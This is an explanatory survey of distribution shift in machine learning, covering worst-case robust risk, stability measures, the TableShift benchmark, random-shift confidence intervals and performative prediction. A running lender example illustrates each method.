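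Suppose the lender is worried about defaults among the borrowers it accepts, and adds δ to the log-odds of default at every score. The default rate is then approximately 0.20 + 0.147δ + 0.036δ². For δ = 0.5 this gives 28.2%, which agrees with the exact figure to one decimal place. For δ = 2 it gives 64%, but the exact figure is 58%, so the method suits small shifts best.

The direction of a shift also matters, and a divergence ball does not account for it. In the simulated hospital, slightly more testing improved the model's predictions, and a fall in testing harmed them more than a rise of the same size.

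The main experiment used artificial photographs of faces, which a network generated from attributes such as baldness and lipstick, so Thams and colleagues could change how common the attributes were and generate new images to match. A classifier predicted gender correctly 91.2% of the time. The researchers allowed 31 conditional probabilities to shift, with λ = 2, and repeated the search on 100 simulated datasets.

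| Search method | Predicted accuracy after the shift it found | Actual accuracy after that shift | Time per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic approximation | 86.3% | 87.4% | 0.01 seconds |
| Reweighting | 82.1% | 88.9% | 2.14 seconds |

The reweighting search found less harmful shifts and greatly overestimated their harm, probably because it tended to select values of δ where noise inflated the estimated risk. In one typical shift found with the quadratic approximation, baldness among older women rose from 4.7% to 10.9% and baldness among younger men fell from 38% to 21%. This suggests the classifier relied on baldness to tell men from women.

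The conclusion depends on λ, because the fall of under 4 percentage points compares with an average fall of 23 points when λ = 8. The experiment also satisfied the method's main assumption by construction. The same network generated all the images, so faces with the same attributes looked the same before and after the shift. If a new camera changed how every face looked, that shift would lie outside the set of shifts the method considers.

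### Moving and reweighting at once

A real shift may both change the mix of cases and alter the cases themselves. The lender might receive more applications from one region and, in the same year, less accurate income figures from everyone. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation through Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, combine the two adversaries by giving each training case a weight, initially 1, and treating the weight as one more coordinate that the adversary can move. Turning a case ẑ with weight 1 into a case z with weight w costs

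a × w × d(z, ẑ) + b × φ(w).

Here d is the squared distance between the inputs, or infinity if the label changes, and φ measures how far the weight is from 1. With φ(w) = w log w − w + 1, the average of φ is the KL divergence. The weights must average 1, which is the "moment constraint" in this method. The user sets the coefficients a and b. An infinite a rules out movement and leaves only worst-case reweighting, while an infinite b leaves only movement.

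Suppose the adversary wants the lender to make more mistakes. A defaulter who scored 57 is 3 points below the cut-off, so raising this person's score to 60 costs 9a per unit of weight. For a defaulter who scored 20, the cost is 1,600a, and the adversary will usually do better to leave the score unchanged and give the case less weight.

For each case, the adversary finds the destination with the highest value of

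g(ẑ) = max over z of [ h × ℓ(z) − a × d(z, ẑ) ],

where h is the value to the adversary of one unit of loss. With the KL version of φ, the new weight is proportional to exp(g(ẑ)/b). A case gains weight if its loss is already high or if a cheap movement can make it high.

Blanchet and colleagues illustrate this with a logistic regression that separates two classes among 200 points in a plane. An adversary that could only reweight the points put most of the weight on a few near the boundary, and one that could only move them moved many a long way. An adversary that could do both did a moderate amount of each. They consider this combined version more reasonable, but they did not compare it with an actual shift, and the user still has to choose the ratio of a to b.

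### The smallest damaging shift

Most methods in earlier sections fix a radius and look for the highest risk within it. Blanchet and colleagues instead fix a level of risk r that the user can't accept, and look for the smallest distribution shift that reaches it. They define the model's stability as the size of that shift. Any smaller shift keeps the risk below r, though a larger one need not be harmful.

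A natural limit for the lender is the point where it stops making money. It earns 1 on a borrower who repays and loses 1.5 on one who defaults, so it breaks even when 40% of its borrowers default. At present 20% do. If the adversary can only reweight borrowers, and b = 1, the smallest shift that reaches 40% doubles the weight of every defaulter and reduces the weight of every repayer by a quarter. Its KL divergence is 0.4 log(0.4/0.2) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.8) = 0.105. A lender with a cut-off of 80 has a default rate of 10% and a stability of 0.31, so only a much larger shift would eliminate its profit.

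With the KL version of φ, the general formula is

stability = max over h ≥ 0 of [ h × r − b log E_P(exp(g/b)) ].

This is a search over the single number h, but each step requires finding the worst destination for every case. For neural networks, Blanchet and colleagues approximate these destinations with gradient ascent, as in adversarial training.

The stability and the worst-case risk at a fixed radius both come from the same curve, which shows how the highest possible risk grows with the size of the shift. To calculate the stability, the user supplies a tolerable loss instead of a radius. This is easier for most lenders, who know their break-even point, while few know what KL radius to choose. But a lender that finds a stability of 0.105 still has to decide whether a shift of that size is likely. Comparing two models doesn't require this judgement, although the ranking can depend on r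 and the prices. Robust satisficing, described earlier, also starts from a tolerable loss, but uses it to choose a model rather than to evaluate one.

In one experiment, Blanchet and colleagues trained neural networks on 2,000 Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then measured stability on another 2,000. Two kinds of robust training gave more stable models than ordinary training. As one would hope, adversarial training helped most when the measure put a small penalty on moving data points, and training with extra emphasis on high-loss cases helped most when it put a small penalty on reweighting them. But the experiment set the unacceptable risk at an average log loss of 3.0. Giving each answer a probability of one half has a log loss of 0.69, so the experiment measured how large a shift would make the models far worse than guessing. The ranking might differ at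 a level of risk that a user would care about.

The same method can measure how much a model depends on one feature, if the adversary may change only that feature. When the unacceptable error rate was set at 40%, the indicator for American Indian race was one of the features in the income data that the network was most sensitive to. The network was right for 82% of people overall but for only 72% of the racial group it served worst. Adversarial training on that one indicator raised this group's accuracy more than adversarial training on all the racial features did. In a dataset of 6,882 Brazilian COVID-19 patients, the models were very sensitive to age. Fitting a separate logistic regression for each age group substantially improved predictions for both the youngest and the oldest patients, as measured by a score that weights deaths and survivals equally.

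### Using knowledge of the kind of shift

Someone who knows what kind of shift has occurred, and has seen some of the new inputs, may not need an adversary. Cai, Jiang and Li (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization*, show with an example how much this knowledge can help. In essence, a trader sees a signal z and can buy one unit of something, sell one unit, or do nothing. The cost of buying is the signal plus random noise, and selling has the opposite cost. She trades only if she is at least 80% sure that the trade will make money.

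If the signal and the noise are both standard normal, the trader does nothing 60% of the time. If a covariate shift then raises the average signal by 2, most signals are far from zero, and a trader who knows about this shift does nothing only 12% of the time. A trader who guards against every shift of up to that size in the two averages does nothing over 95% of the time. The populations she guards against include some in which a given signal implies a different cost, so a signal of 2 is no longer enough for her to be sure.

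For less tidy problems, Cai, Jiang and Li use reweighting to build a range that should contain the unknown cost with a chosen probability. They train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, and the two samples are equally large, the estimated density ratio of new to old inputs is p/(1 − p). They then make the range just wide enough to contain the target share of the reweighted old cases. For label shift with continuous outcomes, they estimate the ratio with kernel mean embeddings.

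They tested this on simulated data with a target of 80%, moving the mean of every input by one standard deviation.

| Number of inputs | Coverage without reweighting | Coverage with classifier weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 78% |
| 4 | 55% | 81% |
| 8 | 42% | 83% |

Reweighting made no difference with two inputs, but with more inputs it restored the coverage that the unweighted method had lost. The shift was a pure covariate shift by design, so the test shows how well the method works when its assumption is true. It did not compare the method with DRO.

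What happens when the assumption is false can be read from their error bound. If the range is calibrated on n cases, the coverage misses its target by at most

(largest weight/smallest weight)/(n + 1) + TV,

where TV is the total variation distance between the new population and the reweighted old one. More calibration cases shrink only the first term. The second can't reach zero if the relation between inputs and costs has changed and the weights depend only on the inputs.

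### Movements that follow shared patterns

Another way to restrict an adversary is to limit the form that movements can take. *Distributionally Robust Risk Evaluation with Low-Rank Perturbations* (Zhu, Wu and Xie, 2026) does this for inputs that are tables of numbers, such as electricity demand in each region at each hour, or the brightness of each pixel in an image. Changes in such tables tend to follow patterns. For example, a heatwave raises electricity demand mostly in certain regions and in the afternoon, so one list of weights for the regions and another for the hours describe the increase well.

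The adversary can therefore add to each input X only a matrix of the form

Z = UCVᵀ.

The columns of U are patterns across the rows of the table (regions, say), and the columns of V are patterns across its columns (hours). All observations share these patterns, but each can have its own small matrix C. With 20 regions and 24 hours, an unrestricted adversary chooses 480 numbers for each day, while an adversary limited to two patterns across regions and three across hours chooses six. Some patterns have a physical basis. For example, Zhu and colleagues cite the finding that images of one matt, convex object under different distant lights lie close to a nine-dimensional space.

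Their main results concern how much worst-case risk this restriction leaves out. Suppose the limit is on the average squared size of the movement, with radius ρ. Find the worst movements without any restriction, and let s be the root-mean-square size of the part of them that the patterns can reproduce. Under conditions that hold for small enough radii, the risk left out lies between

(2λ − L)ρ(ρ − s) and (2λ + L)ρ(ρ − s),

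where L limits the curvature of the loss and λ is the adversary's price per unit of squared movement. The restriction therefore costs nothing if the patterns can reproduce every one of the unrestricted worst movements exactly, and only then.

If the loss is linear in the input, L is zero and the two limits are equal. If the patterns then capture 64% of the squared size of the worst movements, an adversary restricted to these patterns can raise the risk 80% as much as an unrestricted one, since √0.64 = 0.8.

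The patterns that explain most of the variation in the old data, which principal component analysis would find, may therefore be the wrong ones to use. If a forecasting error causes a large loss only in one small region in the evening, the adversary needs a pattern for that region and time, even if demand there has rarely varied. The user has to know which patterns matter for the loss as well as which are plausible.

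To find the worst case for given patterns, Zhu and colleagues add a quadratic term that makes the problem concave, then maximise it by gradient ascent. Each step gives lower and upper limits on the restricted worst-case risk. The two limits meet only if the added term is zero at the solution, as it is when the original problem is well-behaved enough.

A user can also learn the patterns from data. Zhu and colleagues mention CoreFlow, which learns shared row and column patterns and the distribution of C from a collection of matrices. Perturbations from such a model should look like past variation, which makes them believable, but they can leave out a rare change that would do serious harm. Other methods learn a map that sends each old case to its worst version. This makes the worst case easier to compute, but someone still has to decide which movements to allow.

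### What a smaller set leaves out

The lender example illustrates the trade-offs of restricting the adversary. After the rival bank's raid, the KL divergence between the new and old distributions of accepted borrowers is 0.13. The table compares three sets with this radius, which differ only in what the adversary may change.

| What may change | Highest default rate in the set | Contains the raid (25% default)? | Contains the rise in unemployment (30% default)? |
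|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and outcomes | 43% | Yes | Yes |
| Outcomes at each score, but not the mix of scores | 41% | No | Yes |
| The mix of scores, but not the outcomes at each score | 26% | Yes | No |

If the lender allows outcomes to change, it will conclude that it could lose money, since it breaks even at a default rate of 40%. It might then raise its cut-off and turn away good borrowers, although neither the raid nor the rise in unemployment would have made it unprofitable. If it allows only the mix of scores to change, it will believe that at most 26% of its borrowers can default, and a rise in unemployment would cause more defaults than it expected.

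The default rate can stay below the limit even when a change falls outside the set. The raid falls outside the set in which only outcomes change, but its default rate of 25% is well below the 41% limit. The lender was lucky here, because the calculation guarantees nothing about populations outside the set.

The harm from too large a set is usually easy to see, in refused loans or in prediction ranges too wide to be useful. Too small a set gives a low worst-case risk, so the result looks the same as it would for a robust model. Thams and colleagues warn of this false confidence, and add that a low worst-case error doesn't rule out other problems, such as a medical model that relies on a patient's race.

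Computing the worst case for several sets can at least show which assumption matters. A lender that sees worst cases of both 26% and 41% knows that its safety depends on whether people with a given score will keep repaying at the same rate. One year of records can't show whether they will, but records from several years or regions would show how often that rate has changed.

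## What do shifts in real data look like?

Much research on real shifts uses images and text, as in the ImageNet tests described earlier. Tabular data, such as survey answers, loan files and hospital records, have been studied less but are closer to the lender's problem. In these data, the relation between inputs and outcomes often changes along with the mix of inputs, so correcting for covariate shift is often not enough. Models trained against an adversary have not consistently beaten well-tuned ordinary ones. Real shifts tend to do less harm than an adversary would, and evidence from several hundred repeated experiments supports treating some of them as random.

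### Accuracy before and after a shift

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) presents 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks in which the training and test populations differ in a known way. The table shows how much accuracy a tuned ensemble of decision trees lost on eight of them.

| What the model predicts | What differs between the populations | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
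|---|---|---|
| Whether a pupil's next answer is correct | School | −34.5 |
| Repayment of a home equity loan | Outside estimate of the borrower's risk | −22.6 |
| Public health insurance coverage | Disability status | −14.5 |
| Low completion rate at a college | Type of institution | −11.2 |
| Readmission of a diabetic patient | Source of admission | −5.9 |
| Diabetes | Race | −4.5 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Region | −2.6 |
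| Income above $56,000 | Region | −1.3 |

The median drop over all 15 tasks was 5.1 points. Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks on which tuned models had a statistically significant gap, so this figure doesn't show how common harmful shifts are.

The study compared 19 methods, including tree ensembles, neural networks, DRO with χ² and CVaR sets, and group DRO. None had any data from the new population. Across all tasks and methods, accuracy on the training population correlated with accuracy on the new one at 0.81. Some of that correlation probably arises because some tasks are easier than others in both populations.

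No method consistently beat the tree ensembles. On the ten tasks with several training populations, the robust methods tended to have smaller gaps, but only because they were less accurate on the training population. They were no more accurate on the new one. Gardner and colleagues tuned every method for accuracy on the training population, which may have favoured weak robustness settings, but a lender with no data from the new population would have little else to tune on.

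Accuracy fell more on tasks where the share of positive outcomes had changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7. The four largest losses in the table come from the four tasks where this share changed most. Some of this is arithmetic, because overall accuracy depends on the mix of outcomes. A model that is right about 90% of repayers and 60% of defaulters is 84% accurate when four-fifths of people repay and 72% accurate when two-fifths do.

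Methods designed for label shift often lowered accuracy on both populations, although this finding might suggest that they would help. A likely reason is that Gardner and colleagues use "label shift" for any change in the share of outcomes. The rival bank's raid, the rise in unemployment and the broker's applicants all change the lender's share of repayers, but only the broker's case is label shift in the strict sense.

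### Splitting a loss into parts

Cai and colleagues have a method for finding out how much of a fall in performance comes from each type of shift. Let R_P(x) be the model's average loss at input x in the old population P, and R_Q(x) its average loss there in the new population Q. Comparing the two makes sense only at inputs that occur in both populations. The method therefore defines a shared population of inputs, S, whose density is proportional to

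p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

This is large only where both densities are large. The change in loss is then the sum of three differences:

- E_S(R_P) − E_P(R_P), the effect of moving from the old mix of inputs to the shared one;
- E_S(R_Q − R_P), the effect of a change in outcomes at the same inputs;
- E_Q(R_Q) − E_S(R_Q), the effect of moving from the shared mix to the new one.

Suppose the raid and the rise in unemployment hit the lender in the same year. Among the people it accepts, the share scoring above 80 falls from 50% to 25%. The default rate rises from 30% to 40% in the lower band and from 10% to 20% in the upper band. The overall rate rises from 20% to 35%. In the shared population, 64% of people are in the lower band, so the default rate is 22.9% at the old rates and 32.9% at the new ones. The overall increase therefore splits into steps of 2.9 points (20% to 22.9%), 10 points (22.9%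 to 32.9%) and 2.1 points (32.9% to 35%). The raid accounts for the first and third steps, a total of 5 points, and unemployment accounts for the other 10.

With many inputs, nobody can estimate these densities directly, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. When the two samples are the same size, they weight each old case by the probability that it is new and each new case by the probability that it is old. Cases that the classifier can't clearly identify as old or new get the most weight.

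The size of each difference suggests a remedy. In one test, the training data over-represented people aged 25 or under, whose employment is easy to predict. The method attributed most of the loss to the mix of inputs, with much of it coming from the move from the old mix to the shared one. Reweighting the data and retraining raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, most of the loss came from the move to the new mix. Reweighting could not have fixed this, because the data had no older people to weight more heavily. Collecting data on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

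The West Virginia employment model was less accurate in Maryland, and much of the loss came from different outcomes at the same inputs. Cai and colleagues had deliberately left education out of the inputs. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment, so people with the same inputs had different chances of work in the two states. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. Whether a shift is conditional therefore depends on which inputs the modeller includes.

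The method also explained why domain-adversarial training failed on satellite images. This training makes a network learn features that look the same in old and new images. It reduced the loss from changes in the mix of features, as intended, but the relation between features and labels then differed more between old and new images. The network did no better on new images than an ordinary one.

The results describe one model's loss rather than the shift itself, and changes that raise the loss for some people can cancel out changes that lower it for others. If the two populations barely overlap, the middle difference describes very few people.

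### How common are conditional shifts?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used 86,000 model configurations to examine natural shifts between places, times and demographic groups in five tabular datasets. They found that changes in Y given X were the most common kind. Performance fell significantly for 169 pairs of training and test populations, and in 80% of these pairs most of the fall came from changes in Y given X.

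Gardner and colleagues had tentatively suggested the opposite, that covariate shift causes most of the loss not explained by changes in the outcome shares. Their evidence was a correlation of 0.99 between covariate shift and changes in the models' predictions. But a fixed model's predictions depend only on the inputs, so they can change only when the inputs do. The correlation would be high even if conditional shift caused all of the remaining loss.

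In a 2025 revision of their study, Liu and colleagues report that the choice of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) affected DRO's performance more than the choice of uncertainty set or its radius. If one method is tuned more carefully than another, a comparison between them may therefore mostly measure the difference in tuning.

Conditional shifts may be so common because models usually lack some relevant input. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) considers a hidden variable that affects both the inputs and the outcome. When its distribution changes, the mix of inputs, the mix of outcomes and the relation between them can all change at once. Suppose 80% of applicants who score 70 have steady jobs, and 80% of these repay, compared with 30% of the others. The repayment rate at that score is then 70%. If the share with steady jobs falls to 60%,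 the repayment rate at that score falls to 60%. Average scores will probably fall too, if people tend to lose points when they lose steady work.

Reddy and colleagues give a simulated example in which the outcome rises with the input within every population, but populations with higher inputs have lower outcomes. A regression fitted to the pooled data predicted that the outcome falls as the input rises, and group DRO gave a similar result. The regression improved when it was also given an input that carried information about the simulation's hidden variable. This may explain an earlier finding they cite, from 16 tabular datasets, that models using every available input did better under shift than models restricted to inputs thought to cause the outcome.

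### Newer models for tables

The models in TableShift date from 2023 or earlier. Since then, researchers have developed tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on a very large number of tables, many of them synthetic. A user supplies labelled records as part of the input, and the network predicts new cases without further training.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine such models on three TableShift tasks. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. They report that AUC fell by between 0.003 and 0.060 after the shift, and again the models that did better before the shift tended to do better after it. Pretraining on real tables raised AUC but did not make the drop smaller.

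This is weak evidence about the size of the losses. The home-loan task had only 278 test cases from the training population, so sampling error in the AUC is at least about 0.03, as large as many of the reported losses. Loza and colleagues also state that every model got worse on every dataset, but report that a few did slightly better after the shift. The small losses also don't show that the newer models are more robust than tree ensembles. AUC depends only on how a model ranks cases, so a pure label shift leaves it unchanged even when accuracy falls a lot.

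*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) is a broader study of two foundation models and 14 datasets, some made from images and text. It describes the losses of accuracy under distribution shift as ranging from catastrophic to benign, so pretraining on many tables has evidently not eliminated them.

### Repeated experiments at many sites

If conditional shift is common, a modeller needs to know how large it is likely to be, which is hard to estimate without outcomes from the new population. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) examines this question using two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. The projects included 680 studies in total, covering 25 hypotheses at 65 sites.

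Jin and colleagues had each method predict the result at one site using full data from another site but only the participants' characteristics (the covariates) from the site being predicted. They knew the actual outcomes there, so they could check how often each method's interval contained the right answer.

The standard method reweights participants to match the covariates at the new site, then gives an interval that allows only for sampling error. These intervals missed the new site's result too often because they did not account for conditional shift, the difference between sites that remained after reweighting. More participants would not have helped, since a larger sample only narrows the interval around the same wrong value.

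Worst-case intervals, which allow for every conditional shift up to a given size, were instead too wide to be of much use.

Jin and colleagues found that the observable covariate shift often bounded the conditional shift, which normally can't be observed. This pattern appeared only after they standardised both. Roughly, they standardise covariate shift by dividing the change in the covariates by the covariates' spread. For conditional shift, they divide the difference between sites that remains after reweighting by the spread of the outcome that the covariates leave unexplained.

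Standardising shifts can change which one is larger. In the year of the raid and the rise in unemployment, the raid added 5 points to the lender's default rate and unemployment added 10, so the conditional shift was larger in raw terms. But the share of borrowers scoring above 80 fell by 25 points. Whether a borrower scores above 80 is a yes-or-no variable with a standard deviation of 50 points, so the standardised covariate shift is 0.5. Defaults vary around the average for their score band with a standard deviation of 39 points, so the standardised conditional shift is 10/39, or about 0.26. A lender who assumed that the standardised conditional shift was at most 0.5 would allow for 19 points either side of the reweighted estimate of 25%, a wide range that contains the true default rate of 35%.

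Intervals built on this relation were reliable in the replication data and narrower than the worst-case ones. But the laboratories that produced the data were trying to repeat the same experiment, so they had reason to keep conditions similar. Changes in a bank's customers from one year to another may not follow the same pattern.

### A population perturbed at random

The random shift model behind SAGE also explains why the two measures should be related. In *Calibrated inference*, Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2023) attribute these shifts to small errors in data collection, such as convenience sampling or measurement error, and work out their effect on an estimate.

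Divide the population into m small events of equal probability, such as "scores about 70 and repays". Give each event k a random positive weight W_k, drawn independently from the same distribution, and divide by the average weight W̄ so that the probabilities still sum to 1. Let ψ be the quantity of interest, with mean μ and variance σ² in the original population. If the events are small enough, ψ has almost the same value, ψ_k, throughout each one. The mean of ψ then changes by

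(1/m) × the sum over k of (W_k/W̄)(ψ_k − μ).

If all the weights were equal, this sum would be zero, because the differences ψ_k − μ cancel. Unequal weights disturb the balance, in either direction. For large m, the average change is close to zero and its variance is approximately

σ² × v/m, where v = Var(W)/E(W)².

A sample of n cases from the perturbed population adds the usual sampling variance, σ²/n. The total variance of the sample mean, as an estimate of μ, is therefore

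(σ²/n) × (1 + nv/m).

The factor in the second bracket measures how much the shift inflates the ordinary variance, and it doesn't depend on ψ. The same perturbation therefore moves the average age, the average income and the default rate by similar amounts, once each is divided by its own standard deviation. The same relation appears in the replication data. The modeller estimates the strength of the perturbation, v/m, from the covariates and applies it to the unexplained part of the outcome. The model predicts that the shifts are typically similar in size but sets no strict limit, so an interval still has to allow for an unusually large shift.

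The random-weight model also explains why worst-case intervals are wide. The χ² divergence between the original and perturbed populations is about v. An adversary with that budget can move the mean by σ√v by raising the weight of every case above the mean and lowering the weight of every case below it. Random weights on m events mostly cancel, so they typically move the mean by only σ√(v/m). With 100 events, the adversary's change is ten times as large.

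### What this does to a confidence interval

Suppose 80 of the lender's 400 borrowers default, and the lender wants to estimate the long-run default rate. The standard deviation of a single outcome is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, so the standard error is 0.4/√400 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval is 20% ± 3.9 percentage points.

Now suppose this year's borrowers come from a randomly perturbed population, with m = 100 events and weights whose standard deviation is half their mean, so v = 0.25. The variance factor is 1 + 400 × 0.25/100 = 2, so the standard error rises to 2 × √2 = 2.8 points and the interval widens to 20% ± 5.5 points. The table repeats the calculation for larger samples with the same default rate.

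| Borrowers | Interval for sampling error only | Interval that allows for random shift |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | ± 3.9 points | ± 5.5 points |
| 4,000 | ± 1.2 points | ± 4.1 points |
| 40,000 | ± 0.4 points | ± 3.9 points |

Adding more borrowers from the same year cannot narrow the second interval below about 3.9 points. By comparison, an adversary with a χ² budget of 0.25 could put the default rate anywhere from 0% to 40%.

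The variance of the lender's records stays close to σ² whether or not the population has moved, so the lender can't use it to detect the shift. If it knows the long-run averages of several inputs, it can compare them with this year's averages, without having to count events or guess their weights. In a large sample, standardised differences of about 0.05 would imply v/m = 0.0025, the value used in the table.

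Jeong and Rothenhäusler propose another way to estimate the shift, for analysts who have one dataset and several reasonable ways of estimating the same quantity. For example, an economist might estimate a policy's effect by regression with different sets of control variables. If the estimates would agree in the unperturbed population, their disagreement reflects both sampling error and random shift. Suppose five uncorrelated, equally precise estimates are 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.3. Their mean is 2.0 and the root-mean-square deviation from it is 0.2. Dividing this deviation by √(5 − 1) and multiplying by 2.78, the value from the t-distribution for five estimates, gives an interval of 2.0 ± 0.28.

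Near-copies of one regression share the same errors, so adding them doesn't make the result more trustworthy. It also makes the calculation unstable. If the estimates would disagree even in the unperturbed population, the interval usually becomes too wide. The proof covers only shifts of about the same size as sampling error, though Jeong and Rothenhäusler expect the method to be useful for larger ones.

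### Shifts that have a direction

Jin and colleagues limit their claim to replications in which nobody deliberately changed how participants were recruited. A deliberate change, such as the raid, can alter one covariate a great deal and leave everything else unchanged. With the weights used above, the share of borrowers scoring above 80 would typically move by 2.5 points, so a fall of 25 points would be a ten-standard-deviation event. If the raid had come without a rise in unemployment, there would have been no conditional shift, but a lender relying on the covariates would still have allowed for one of 19 points.

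The random-shift model is even less suited to people who react to a lender's rule, because their changes all go the same way. Suppose every applicant who scores between 55 and the cut-off of 60 raises their score to 60 without becoming any more likely to repay. The average score rises by an eighth of a point, or 0.004 standard deviations. A lender who treated this as a random shift and looked only at the average score would expect the default rate among accepted applicants to move by about 0.3 percentage points in either direction. It actually rises by 2.5 percentage points, from 20% to 22.5%, because every applicant whose score changed crossed the cut-off.

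## How can a population's response to a model be described?

When people react to a model, the population it applies to depends on the model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) describes this dependence with a distribution map, a function D from the model's parameters θ to the population that results from deploying that model. For the lender, θ is the cut-off, so D(60) is the population of scores and outcomes that results from a cut-off of 60.

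The map is hard to determine. A lender that has only ever used a cut-off of 60 has seen the map's value only at that cut-off. In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) know of no dataset built by deploying many models and recording how a real population responds to each. Researchers therefore usually derive the map from assumptions about how people behave.

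### What a distribution map assumes

The map is fixed, so the same model always produces the same population. If the lender raises its cut-off from 60 to 70 and then returns to 60, it must find the same applicants as the first time. In causal terms, D(θ) is the result of an intervention that sets the parameters to θ and leaves everything else alone. The map excludes the effects of a recession that begins in the same year as a new cut-off, though a lender comparing that year with the one before could easily mistake them for a response to the cut-off.

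The map also combines everyone's responses into a single population, without recording who did what. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, prove that any map can arise from some pattern of individual behaviour, provided that the share of positive outcomes stays fixed. The map is enough to calculate the lender's losses, but not to work out how much effort applicants made or which of them made it.

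Perdomo and colleagues measure the strength of a response by its sensitivity ε, the smallest number for which

earth mover's distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖

holds for every pair of models. If ε is zero, nobody responds.

As written, D depends on the model's exact parameters, which few people affected by the model will see. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe versions of D that depend only on the model's predictions, so two models that make the same predictions for everyone produce the same population.

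### Features, outcomes and participation

People can change their features, such as a credit score, to get a better decision. A model can also change outcomes even when the features stay the same. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank charges a higher interest rate to an applicant it thinks is risky, and the larger payments make default more likely. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the bank might solve this problem by predicting the risk of default at a stated interest rate.

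Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong. Some US school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. Suppose pupils with a certain record graduate 60% of the time without help and 75% of the time with it, and the school has always helped them. A new model trained on the school's records will predict 75%. If the school stops helping these pupils because of that prediction, 60% of them will graduate.

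Kehrenberg and colleagues credit Kim and Perdomo with naming this case outcome performativity. The features x keep their distribution, and each person's outcome depends only on x, chance and the prediction made for that person. The modeller therefore needs only the probability of each outcome for a given x and a given prediction, rather than the whole map. For the pupils above, these probabilities are 60% and 75%. Records from a single model usually reveal only one of them, because the model gives the same prediction to everyone with the same x. The assumption fails if help is scarce, because giving a place to one pupil then means denying it to another.

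Finally, a model can change who takes part. Suppose that a fifth of the lender's applicants are self-employed, and that half of these go elsewhere because the model treats them badly. Their share falls from 20% to 11%, although nobody's score or chance of repayment has changed. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a map of this kind for two groups,

D(θ) = p₁(θ)D₁ + p₂(θ)D₂,

where the shares p₁ and p₂ depend on the model but the populations D₁ and D₂ do not. Reweighting old records by group can reproduce this response, as long as both groups are in the records.

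### Deriving the map from people's incentives

The most common way to derive a map is strategic classification, which Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, set out as a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". The Jury publishes a classifier f, which gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for refusal. The Contestant, who starts with features x, then changes them to the x′ that maximises

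f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where c(x, x′) is the cost of the change. This x′ is the best response. Acceptance is worth 2 here (the difference between 1 and −1), so people change their features only if they can gain acceptance for a cost of less than 2. The Jury moves first and chooses f with these responses in mind. It wants its decisions to be right for people's original features.

Suppose that acceptance is worth 10 points of effort to each of the lender's applicants, and that raising a score by one point takes one point of effort. With the cut-off at 60, everyone who scores between 50 and 60 moves to exactly 60. Those below 50 would need more effort than acceptance is worth, and those above 60 have no reason to raise their scores. Suppose also that these moves don't change anyone's chance of repayment.

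| | Before the response | After the response |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 40% | 50% |
| Repay, among those accepted | 80% | 75% |
| Mean score | 50 | 50.5 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| Share scoring exactly 60 | 0% | 10% |

The lender's risk rises from 0.30 to 0.3125, the same as if it had used a cut-off of 50 and nobody had responded. The earth mover's distance is only 0.5 points, because a tenth of the applicants moved 5 points on average. The mean and standard deviation barely change, and reweighting the old scores cannot put a tenth of the population at exactly 60.

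All of this describes the population after people have finished adapting, which could take years. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, whose work Kehrenberg and colleagues summarise, make each period's population depend on the previous one as well as on the model. If half of the applicants who have not yet adapted do so each year, the lender accepts 45% in the first year, 47.5% in the second, and closer to 50% each year after that. A lender that measured the response after one year would find only half of the eventual change.

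The jump to exactly 60 comes from the all-or-nothing reward. Suppose instead that the lender accepted everyone but lowered the interest rate steadily as scores rose, so that each extra point was worth b to an applicant. If raising a score by d points costs kd²/2, the net gain is bd − kd²/2, which is highest when d = b/k. Except near the top of the scale, everyone then raises their score by the same amount, so the change in the mean describes the whole response.

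### When the best rule is easy to find

With many features, the Jury would seem to face an enormous search, because it has to work out everybody's best response to every classifier. Hardt and colleagues show that the search is easy for separable costs, which have the form

c(x, x′) = max(0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)).

In their example, a school uses the number of books in a household to predict how well a child will do. Going from 50 books to 100 means paying for 50 books, and getting rid of books costs nothing. Whether a person can afford to be accepted depends only on the cheapest set of features that the classifier accepts. The Jury can accept everything that costs at least as much as this set without changing who gets in, so it only has to choose one threshold. It tries each possible threshold on the training cases, works out who would reach it, and keeps the one with the fewest errors.

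For general costs, approximating the best classifier is NP-hard even when the Jury knows every person's correct label. But *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) argues that separable costs are unrealistic, because they require that moving between any two sets of features be free in at least one direction. Yet an applicant with savings but no steady job and one with a steady job but no savings would each find it costly to become like the other. The paper allows more general costs and lets people value acceptance differently.

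Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. It was more accurate than a standard linear classifier after even a small amount of gaming, including when they gave it a somewhat wrong cost function. However, they simulated spammers who always made the best response to the classifier, so the experiment did not test how well the method works when its assumptions about people's behaviour are wrong.

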